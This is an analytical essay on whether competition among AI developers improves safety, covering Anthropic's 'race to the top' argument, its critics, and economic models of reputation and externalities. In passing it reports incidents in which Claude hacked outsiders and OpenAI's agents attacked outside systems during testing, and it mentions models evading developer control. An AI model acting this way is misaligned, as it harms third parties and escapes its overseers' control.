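# Race-to-the-top arguments: does competition among AI developers improve safety?

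## What "race to the top" means in AI development

In a "race to the top" in AI development, competing companies raise their safety standards, either because a rival has raised its own or because safety wins them business, staff or public approval. In a "race to the bottom", they lower their standards because rivals gain speed or sales by lowering theirs. The competitors are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Observers disagree about whether competition mostly raises or lowers standards, and about whether any race to the top goes far enough.

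### The companies and their safety documents

Few companies belong to this group. In an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that until shortly before then only three to five companies, all American, could build frontier models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which Amodei and others founded after leaving OpenAI at the end of 2020, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes Gemini. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. Meta, which owns Facebook, built Llama. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became widely known in January 2025 with a model that performed close to the American ones.

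Meta and DeepSeek have both released open-weight models, which means they published the numerical parameters set during training so that anyone can run and modify the models. Developers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, and other people can remove the safeguards.

Much of what outsiders know about a developer's safety work comes from two kinds of document. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework, or scaling policy, is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. The first safety framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023).

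That policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A program that only plays chess is at level 1. Level 2 models, which Anthropic said included its models at the time, show early signs of dangerous capability but give someone trying to build a weapon little more help than a search engine would. A level 3 model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised not to release such a model if expert testers could get it to meaningfully assist with catastrophic misuse. If capabilities advanced faster than safeguards, Anthropic had to pause training. The company credited the underlying idea to ARC Evals, an outside group that tests AI models.

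AI developers revise their safety frameworks. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened its promise in February 2026, so that it would no longer delay possibly dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

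### Where the phrase comes from

The terms "race to the top" and "race to the bottom" come from an argument about American company law. A US company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and that state sets the rules between its managers and shareholders and collects a tax in return. Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis complained in 1933 that states were competing to have the laxest rules. William Cary, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, made the lasting version of this complaint in 1974. He argued that because managers choose where to incorporate, a state that wants the tax revenue will write rules that favor managers at shareholders' expense.

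Ralph Winter, then a law professor, replied in 1977 that managers also need investors' money. If a company's rules let managers enrich themselves, investors pay less for its shares. The company then pays more to raise capital, and the low share price makes it a target for a takeover in which the managers lose their jobs. Ahdieh (2009), in *Trapped in a Metaphor*, found that the phrase "race to the top" does not appear in Winter's original article. Winter used the phrase in 1982, but by 1989 he claimed only a "leisurely walk".

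Ahdieh objected that later scholars had conflated two competitions. States compete for managers' business, while managers compete for investors' money, and he argued that only the competition for money protects shareholders. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, raised a different objection, that Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, faces its main competitive pressure from the federal government, which can take over an issue from the states.

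Both objections apply to AI. The benefits of competition depend on whom developers are trying to please, since a practice that appeals to business customers may do nothing for bystanders. Apparent effects of competition may instead come from legislation that companies expect.

Scholars of product regulation use the term "California effect", which most writers credit to the political scientist David Vogel, for cases where rules move towards those of the stricter jurisdiction, as when other states adopted California's environmental standards. They call movement in the other direction the "Delaware effect". California's standards were law, though, so a company that hopes for a similar effect from a voluntary policy is starting from something weaker.

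Anthropic brought the phrase into AI. When it announced its 2023 policy, Anthropic hoped that if other leading developers adopted the policy as a standard, competition would push them to solve safety problems, because solving them would be the way to keep building larger models. Later that year, the introduction to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* extended this hope to governments, so that companies and countries would build on each other's frameworks. *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among Anthropic's values, next to the assertion that "the market agrees". *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei was still defending the idea three years after the announcement.

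In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of Anthropic, points out that the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are feasible and using market-like forces to get the rest of the industry to adopt them. The phrase can be misread as building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

### Four claims under one name

An early reader of the 2023 announcement asked, in the comment *I don't think I understand / buy this "race to the top" idea*, whether the main incentive was supposed to be customers who demand safety, outside regulators, or a company's wish to pass its own safety thresholds so that it can keep scaling. The confusion was understandable, because "race to the top" refers to at least four claims, any one of which could be true while the others are false.

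One race-to-the-top argument is that buyers reward safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the standard economic reasoning and its conditions. If a company knows how safe its product is, buyers can find out too (before the sale or from the harm that follows), and they prefer safer products and act on that preference, then an unsafe product will sell less or at a lower price, and the company's reputation will suffer. Something like this happened in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users. People complained, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised fixes, some for the same day.

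The reasoning is weaker when there is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people outside the transaction that the price does not reflect. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault in more than 8,000 vehicles. Faulty brakes endanger the driver who chose the car, but also pedestrians who had no say in the purchase. AI products could similarly harm many people who never bought them, for example if a chatbot helped someone plan a cyberattack.

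Emulation, the claim that developers copy each other's good practices, does not depend on customers. One developer works out a test or policy at its own expense, and others adopt it because it now costs little to copy or because not having it has become embarrassing. At the CFR event, Amodei gave the example of the scaling policy, which he said the other companies all adopted within months. He added that his company sometimes copies the others.

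Safety may also attract staff and public approval. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down. He writes that those companies almost always took much more interest in the practice afterward. Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage, likes the mechanism but suspects that the recruits' explanations are not fully reliable. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name a practice that Anthropic is proud of, which leads rivals to overestimate how much recruits care.

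Finally, some people hold that having many developers is itself a safeguard. If companies build and test their models by different methods, the same hidden flaw is less likely to appear in all of them. Rivals also have the skill and motive to find fault with one another. For example, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised the way Anthropic had ruled out dangerous research ability in one of its models. Because this argument depends on variety, it could hold even if no company raised its standards, and it could fail if very careful companies all used the same methods.

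### The opposite claim

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, wrote their paper mainly to explain how competition could make safety worse. Careful development takes money and time because a developer has to test, do extra research, delay some releases and abandon some projects. If the first company to market gains customers and scarce talent and hardware, a company that takes the extra months may lose all of these to one that does not. Every company might prefer that all of them be careful and still find that being careful alone puts it at too great a disadvantage, which makes safety a collective action problem. Game theorists have built formal models on the same logic.

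The argument depends on how much being first is worth. Askell and colleagues grant that latecomers do better in many industries because they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. A weak first-mover advantage, they say, would reduce the pressure to compromise on safety. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, thinks that pressure is already strong. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he accuses OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft of failing to keep voluntary commitments and undercutting one another on safety to ship faster.

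A race to the top and a race to the bottom can happen at once, even within one company. A developer can make its product more reliable in every way customers would notice while shortening its tests for dangers that are invisible to them.

### Raising practices and reaching a sufficient standard

Much of the dispute depends on which of two claims is being made. The modest claim is that competition improves some developers' safety practices, and examples of practices that improved because of competition are enough to support it. The strong claim is that competition makes every developer whose models could do serious damage safe enough. Supporting that claim requires knowing how careful the least careful of these developers is, and roughly how much care the danger calls for.

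How much the least safe developer matters depends on the type of harm. A coding assistant's errors mostly hurt its own users, so if three companies out of six improve, the customers of those three benefit. But if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, good safeguards at five companies do little against a person who can use the sixth. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* argues more generally that voluntary codes are only as good as their weakest link.

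*Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Steven Adler had left OpenAI, where he worked on safety. Three months later, in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, Adler applied the same reasoning to the race to the top, arguing that it has to come with minimum practices that "lift up the floor". The spread of safety frameworks shows why he was worried about minimum practices. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time.

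The strong proposition can fail because a company is slow or unwilling to follow the leader, or because the leader's own practices are not good enough. In the second case, every developer could copy the leader faithfully and still be unsafe. Mowshowitz thinks the leader's practices do fall short, and calls Anthropic's "top" "still woefully inadequate".

Anthropic's chief executive does not rely on the strong proposition either. When he postponed training the company's next model in November 2026, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he also asked for legislation. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, he wants mandatory independent testing and regulators with the power to block training or release when the risk is unacceptable. A company can believe in leading by example and still want a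 law for those who do not follow. People still disagree about how much the example achieves, and what harm it does if the company setting it is also racing.

### Events, September 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic puts the first safety framework into effect. |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework. |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. |
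| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases a model close to the American frontier. |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its Frontier AI Framework. |
| April 2025 | OpenAI promises fixes after a GPT-4o update makes the model flatter users. |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic loosens its pledge to delay dangerous development, as The Star reports. |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei publishes the first part of "We Must Pace the Frontier". |
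| 29 September 2026 | Six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. |
| 21 October 2026 | Constantin reports Amodei's defence of the race to the top. |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model, as ABC News reports. |
| 1 December 2026 | IANS reports Anthropic's planned trial of a 14-day wait before new models help build their successors. |

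## The case for leading by example

Dario Amodei thinks the odds of an AI disaster depend on the safeguards developers build, the care they take in training, and their willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. But several companies can build powerful AI, so a careful developer that changes nobody else's behavior leaves most of the danger in place. Amodei's claim for Anthropic is therefore that the overall risk, including the risk from rivals' models, is lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

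Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without Anthropic. In the CFR talk, Amodei offered a substitute comparison, calling the years since he left OpenAI "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building the technology. That comparison might show which company behaves better, but it is a poor test of the race to the top. If Anthropic's example improves OpenAI, OpenAI is no longer an independent control, and a stronger influence should make the two companies look more alike.

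### How an example is supposed to spread

Amodei describes three channels: published safety techniques, practices that attract staff, and public analyses of risk.

The simplest case of leading by example is a safety technique that other companies can adopt. Dario Amodei's main example at CFR was mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained model's internals to find out why it behaves as it does. He said Anthropic had paid a team to do this for about four years with no commercial return, and had published all of the work. He also mentioned constitutional AI, a way of training a model to follow a written set of principles, which the developer can show to legislators. One company pays for the research and everyone can use the results, so a rival that finds a method useful has reason to adopt it, even if it doesn't admire Anthropic or fear losing staff to it. But a rival may not find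 the method useful, and research that earned Anthropic nothing for four years won't look like an obvious investment, even if the papers are free.

Rivals have to give something up to copy practices such as a testing regime or a promise to delay a release, so they need some pressure to do it. In Amodei's best-developed example of such pressure, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates and that many of them joined because of such a practice.

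The request matters because a company that loses a candidate may never learn why, or may assume the reason was money. If several candidates in a row name the same practice, the company can weigh adopting it against losing more people. Amodei says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. He compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand because they are decentralized and often implicit, which he thinks leads people to underestimate them.

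The comparison fits the recruiting story imperfectly, because Smith's traders serve the public without intending to, whereas here a chief executive asks people to deliver a message. That adds to Mowshowitz's doubt about how far rivals should trust what recruits tell them, since a new employee has an obvious reason to do what the boss has asked. Amodei also does not identify the practices or the companies, and he reports only that the companies became more interested, which is easier than changing what they do. His story is good evidence that a company can influence rivals through recruiting, but weak evidence of how much.

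Public risk analysis, in which a developer publishes detailed accounts of what its models can do and what could go wrong, can help society oversee the whole industry. Some of this work happens in private. At CFR, Amodei described how Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, takes its results to national security officials. Judging how much danger a model adds requires both the company's knowledge of what the model can do and the officials' knowledge of what terrorists and hostile states can already do without it.

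Published reports can serve a similar purpose for everyone else. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, values the risk reports he has seen from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google because they often disclose things that are alarming or embarrassing for the company. But he worries that they depend on good faith. He does not know how to specify a report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic if it decided to.

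### Why the front matters, and how much

Amodei holds that a company does more to raise its rivals' safety standards when it is in the lead. This is plausible because rivals can blame a careful developer's caution if it falls behind, but they lose that excuse when it has the best model on the market. By then they are probably also losing job candidates and customers to it.

Anthropic has described the size of this advantage in different ways. According to a list of complaints reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company commented after the White House accord of September 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place". In a post on X on 21 October, which Mowshowitz also reprints, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Constantin paraphrased this as saying that the strategy only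 works there, which is a stronger claim than Amodei made. By the end of November, Amodei wrote in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind but "just doesn't work quite as powerfully".

The October and November versions can both be true if "at the frontier" means somewhere in the leading group, but they suggest different conduct. A company that would keep most of its influence in second place can fall back when staying ahead would require rushing. If it would lose nearly all of its influence, it can defend almost any acceleration as a safety measure. Mowshowitz uses the weaker version to point out that, by Amodei's own account, Anthropic could race to the top from second or joint first place. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and calls this a real tension.

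He denies, however, that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". In such a rush, any delay is a setback, and a rival's safety practices stop mattering once the rival has lost. A company that leads by example is instead trying to improve the practices of rivals that stay in business. A delay can itself set an example, which is one way to read Anthropic's decisions to hold back its Mythos models and postpone its next training run.

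Amodei still accepts some of the rush when the competitors are countries rather than companies, though. He opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In 2023 he hoped that countries, too, would build on one another's frameworks. At CFR he supported talks with China but found it hard to imagine either side slowing down significantly when the technology had so much economic and military value. He now proposes coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. So the theory offers a way to influence other companies, mostly American ones, but he relies largely on other tools for rival states.

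### What has to be true for it to work

Rivals and recruits can respond only to what they can see, such as a published policy. They can't see how a company uses an unreleased model internally unless someone reports on it. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, could make more of this visible. They also provide a fairly clear example of the response Amodei predicts. After Anthropic committed to having them, Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, as The Indian Express reported in *The AI safety debate*. But promising this access is easier than providing it, and Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised.

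Rivals also have to be able to copy a safety practice without giving up too much. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amodei told other developers how much work the first scaling policy had taken. He spent 10–20% of his time on it for three months, and one of his co-founders spent half of theirs. Teams working on security and testing then had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of meeting the policy's requirements on time. A rival that reads the finished policy can skip much of the drafting, but it still has to do most of the hiring. Going second helps even less with a delayed release. The rival may lose less ground if the first company is still waiting, but it still gives up its own revenue. The theory should therefore work best for published techniques and written policies, and worst when a developer has to hold back a model, feature or training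 run at a loss.

The recruiting mechanism also works only if rivals want the same people. A candidate who turns down OpenAI for Anthropic can tell OpenAI why, but a developer she never applied to won't hear from her. Customers have to want the practice, or at least tolerate it, because otherwise a competitor profits by not adopting it. For example, Constantin reports that Amodei said Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

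Even when rivals adopt a practice, Anthropic's example may not be the reason. Dubach observes in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could also explain why competing developers ended up with similar safety frameworks. The timing does little to show how much each mattered. Amodei told CFR that other companies followed Anthropic's scaling policy within months, but he had presented that policy to a summit of governments within weeks of publishing it. Companies deciding whether to write their own could see both Anthropic's example and the possibility of regulation.

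The remaining condition is that the standard being copied is high enough, and this is where Amodei's critics press hardest.

### The exchange with Nathan Calvin

Amodei's October post was a reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI safety bill had leaked, and Calvin thought the company's response to the backlash missed the main issue. He listed nine things he thought fitted badly with Anthropic's public position. Mowshowitz sums up the list as the question of what Anthropic even is.

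Four items concerned speed: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending to accelerate AI research, and Anthropic's statement that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Two concerned weaker written policies. The other three were the draft bill, the "second place" comment, and a letter to Congress that attributed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders to misconfigured tests rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

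Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and the four items on speed as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. His main reply was that a good part of what Calvin criticized follows from the theory. If influence comes from being at the frontier, then a company needs chips and computing power to have it. This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test against Anthropic's conduct, because both sacrificing speed and pursuing it can count as following the theory.

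He therefore gave his own list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. They included supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law, when backing regulation was politically risky for the company; adopting the biological safeguards; delaying Mythos; supporting export controls; refusing to sell to companies controlled from China; and clashing with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost, but he believes other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

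A list of sacrifices is a good answer to doubts about Anthropic's sincerity, but the race-to-the-top argument also requires that other developers responded. On two of these items, rivals seem to have done the opposite. Some use Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI is ceasing to support export controls. SB 53 is a better case for Amodei, because a law binds companies that would never have followed Anthropic's example.

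### Whether the "top" is high enough

Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic's "top" is inadequate rests on his judgment of how hard the problem is. He argues that the strategy makes sense only if good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level. If the problems are harder than that, the standard Anthropic sets will fail, and Anthropic will meanwhile have encouraged others to race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He calls running both the race to the top and the race to superintelligence "not a great deal" in that case. He also finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such systems safely.

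Some of Amodei's own statements support the worry. In his 2023 remarks he said that keeping a dangerous model from giving out weapons information, even under expert attack, would require research breakthroughs. For still more capable models, he expected developers to need a detailed understanding of the model's inner workings to make an affirmative case that it was safe. At CFR he said there was "no way to be sure" what a model would do, however much one tested it. These statements don't rule out safe AI, but they do mean that whether the "top" is adequate depends on research that was unfinished when Anthropic began asking others to follow. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which leaves the judgment with Anthropic.

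Amodei's other answer is law, and he told the 2023 summit that scaling policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Part 2 of his essay, published on 30 November 2026, goes further. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, he says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not shield a company from liability. Besides independent testing and the power to block models, the proposals include mandatory risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, and safety thresholds they must meet before proceeding, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

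A legal minimum works well against a rival that won't follow the leader's example. It helps less when the leader's own standard is too low, because a law modeled on the leader's practice has the same faults. To answer Mowshowitz, the law would have to require more than Anthropic already does, and Amodei's outline would do so in one respect. It suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor, while the trial Anthropic has planned for itself lasts 14 days.

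The draft bill that leaked in October was much less demanding. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The risk also had to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that evade their developer's control. The bill could also have overridden stronger state laws.

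Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the thresholds came from existing California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also promised clearer language on what states could still do. Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that thresholds this high would have missed the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during testing. Amodei's November essay is closer to the critics' position on state law, so public criticism may have influenced Anthropic, as the theory's supporters hope Anthropic will influence others.

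Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, noting that the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning the race. The draft bill makes that question somewhat more pressing. A leading company's practices can show legislators what is feasible, but the company also has a commercial interest in where they set the minimum.

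## The case that customers and reputation discipline developers

A developer that ignores Anthropic's example still has to sell its models. If customers avoid AI that fails or misbehaves, careless developers can lose sales to more careful rivals, so competition should make products safer.

### The view that unsafe AI does not sell

Before a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told The Hub (2023) that only people with bad intentions have an incentive to build dangerous machines: "If they're dangerous, people will not want them." At a press event in Paris that month, he said that if you realize AI isn't safe, "you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). His favorite comparison is the jet engine. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, he argues, but engineers later put enormous effort into the problem, and people now fly without worrying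 about it.

LeCun's examples support a narrower claim than the one he makes. He mentions nuclear-powered cars and rockets as promising ideas that people dropped because they were too dangerous. But he also says that the US government was funding the rocket project, so its end doesn't show customers refusing to buy. Airlines, by contrast, did need willing passengers. LeCun repeated the aviation comparison in a TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, and the editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind today's air safety. The industry learned what to fix from crashes, which is acceptable only if no single crash is too large. LeCun thinks AI will meet that condition because developers will start with systems much less intelligent than people and improve them gradually.

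Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that market forces will be the main reason organizations keep AI under human control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. They also argue that a system has to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with important tasks.

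Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from self-driving cars, where they believe safety helped cause the differences in companies' success. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Cruise was more aggressive than Waymo, had worse safety results, and was due to shut down in 2025. Tesla has also been aggressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave open how much this will hurt the company.

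That is probably right, but four companies are a small sample, and Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator took away its license, partly on behalf of pedestrians and other drivers who had never bought a ride. The case shows that carelessness can ruin an AI company, but it is much weaker evidence that customers alone would have ruined Cruise. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation small but helpful, and they want safety rules wherever market incentives fall short.

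Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a market in which competition worked against safety. When TikTok's recommendation-heavy feed drew users, its competitors copied it, and critics have blamed such feeds for many social harms. Those harms damage a company's reputation less than car crashes do, because a crash is usually easy to trace to the car, while researchers still dispute how much harm a feed does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media.

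### How reputation can enforce a promise

In 1970, George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find the price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, and buyers then offer even less. Similarly, a developer that spends heavily on safety can't charge for it if customers can't distinguish that developer from one that skipped the work.

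Repeat business can give a seller a reason to keep a promise that no court enforces. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, found that the price must be high enough above the costs the seller could recover by leaving the business. The seller then earns a profit on every future sale, and it will keep its promise if those profits are worth more than what it would gain by cheating.

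How much extra they must pay depends on how much a cheat can save before anyone notices, as Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explained. Suppose a good product costs *c* to make and the worst product anyone can sell costs *c*₀. Customers discover the difference after one period, and the interest rate for that period is *r*. A seller that cheats saves *c* − *c*₀ once, after which nobody will pay its high price *p* again. An honest seller keeps earning *p* − *c* in every later period, which is worth (*p* − *c*)/*r* today. Honesty pays if that amount is at least as large as the saving, so the lowest price that supports good quality is

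*p* = *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀).

If customers take longer to notice a drop in quality, each period is longer, so *r* is higher and the premium has to be larger. In Shapiro's account, the premium also repays the seller's investment in building a reputation.

An AI developer's customers might never find out that it broke a promise. A firm that cares only about profit therefore keeps its promise when the chance of detection, multiplied by the present value of the premium it would lose, exceeds what it would save by cheating.

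Suppose a developer earns an extra $30 million a year because customers believe it tests its models thoroughly. If that income continues indefinitely, it is worth $30 million ÷ 0.10, or $300 million, at a discount rate of 10%. Skipping the tests would save $100 million. With a 20% chance that customers find out, the expected loss is only $60 million, so the developer skips the tests. It runs them if the chance is above one third, because the expected loss is then more than the $100 million saved.

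The answer also depends on how much a company values future income and how easily its customers can leave. A company that expects a rival to overtake it soon should put less value on income several years away. At a discount rate of 30%, the same premium is worth only $100 million, so even if detection were certain, the company would lose only as much as it saved. A race can therefore weaken the incentive to protect a reputation before anyone cuts a test, which is part of the collective-action argument against competition. At the original discount rate, if half the premium would survive a scandal because switching models is troublesome, the chance of detection needed to keep the company honest doubles to two thirds.

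Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, worried that customers might eventually have no other developer to switch to. A frontier model is very expensive to train but cheap to supply to each additional customer, so the largest company has the lowest average cost. They thought the market therefore tended toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Because monopoly would weaken market discipline, they wanted regulators to set safety and quality standards for the most capable models, much as regulators do for public utilities. They also saw a possible benefit in concentration, since a company with fewer competitors has less reason to rush a release. At the end of 2026 customers could still choose among several frontier developers, so many could credibly threaten to leave.

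### What buyers can and cannot observe

Customers are more likely to notice some kinds of safety problems than others. A business can test for some before it buys, for example by giving two models the same hundred customer complaints and comparing the replies. Others show up with use. A programmer finds out fairly soon whether a coding assistant keeps breaking things, and users noticed GPT-4o's flattery without an auditor's help.

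In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence qualities" for qualities of a product that buyers can't readily judge even after using it. They gave the example of an appendix operation. The patient's experience afterward may be the same whether the surgeon removed a healthy appendix or a diseased one, so the patient has to trust the surgeon or pay someone else to check.

Much of what frontier developers call safety is a credence quality, one that customers can't judge even after using the product. A chatbot's users can't tell how well its developer protects the model from theft, or how hard its testers tried to extract instructions for a weapon. Customers can't infer much from a long record without disaster either. If carelessness creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, about nine in ten careless developers will get through a decade without one.

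Askell and colleagues compare this to aviation software, which passengers can't evaluate for themselves. Customers could wait for failures and then avoid the companies responsible, but by then the harm might be irreversible. They also point out that a developer may be wrong about its own product's safety. The reputation condition applies to a company that knows it is cutting corners and fears exposure. A company that wrongly believes its model is safe doesn't expect to be exposed, so even a severe penalty may not change its behavior.

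Even where customers can judge quality, reputation takes time to reflect it. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputation can therefore work only imperfectly. Sellers who choose their quality once and for all choose a lower quality than they would if buyers were fully informed. AI developers choose again with every model. This helps by giving customers many chances to leave, but customers judge each new model partly by how the old one behaved. A developer could therefore use a reputation earned through careful testing to sell a later model that it rushed to release.

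Reputation can reward quality even when buyers judge it imperfectly. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets in which buyers can't fully assess a product even after using it. Better companies still ended up with more customers, because fewer people left dissatisfied and word of mouth brought in new ones. He also found that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality, which is mildly encouraging for AI, where training is expensive. But his mechanism depends on dissatisfied customers. If an AI provider quietly skipped its biological weapons tests, its customers would get the same helpful answers as before and have no reason to complain.

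### Harm to people who are not customers

Even perfectly informed customers would have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Suppose a $50 million safeguard removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. The safeguard prevents $100 million of expected harm, twice what it costs, so society should want it. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lost sales and damage to its own business, the safeguard would save it only $10 million in expected losses. A developer that cares only about profit would not spend $50 million on it.

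This is a serious problem for LeCun's claim that only people with bad intentions have an incentive to build dangerous machines. The developer in the example doesn't want an accident, which would cost it $1 billion, but it has no financial reason to spend as much on prevention as everyone else would like. Krueger, an AI researcher commenting on the 2023 debate, called the "we'll make it safe" argument "bogus" because he regards protection from existential catastrophe as a common good, which he expects companies to undersupply.

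The same problem arises in less dramatic cases. Some courts buy software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. If the software is biased, it harms the defendant rather than the court that bought it. Askell and colleagues give this example and another, the loss of trust in online information, for which it would be hard to hold any single company responsible. They also describe Microsoft's request for regulation of facial recognition. A company may want to prevent people from misusing its product but find that the safeguards cost more than they return unless the law makes every seller take precautions.

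Companies sometimes pay for safety that brings them no profit. Askell and colleagues stress that the people who run and work for AI companies care about more than money, and that a purely profit-driven company is something like a worst case. A developer might buy the $50 million safeguard because its staff don't want to hurt anyone. But market discipline is attractive because it should also work on developers with less scrupulous staff.

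Anthropic's experience suggests that customers pay for part of its safety work. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* says this focus has helped the company win large business customers. Yet Fortune (2025) also reported Dario Amodei saying that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes this pressure harder to bear. These claims can both be true if businesses reward the precautions that protect them and Anthropic funds its other precautions itself.

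### How liability, insurance, audits and procurement change the calculation

Liability law makes a developer pay for harm to others. In the safeguard example, the developer bears a tenth of the harm and declines to add the safeguard. If courts made it bear more than half, its expected saving would exceed $50 million and the safeguard would become a good investment. Narayanan and Kapoor think something like this explains why older industries became safer. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed at the expense of safety while other people bore the costs. That competition faded once regulation shifted those costs to the companies. Askell and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety.

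Liability requires establishing who caused the harm, and AI can make that difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a criminal who uses a model to write a persuasive email to a company's employee. Nothing available to the model shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud, and the harmful part of the plan may exist only in the criminal's software. A court could reasonably disagree with the victim about how much of the loss the model's developer should cover.

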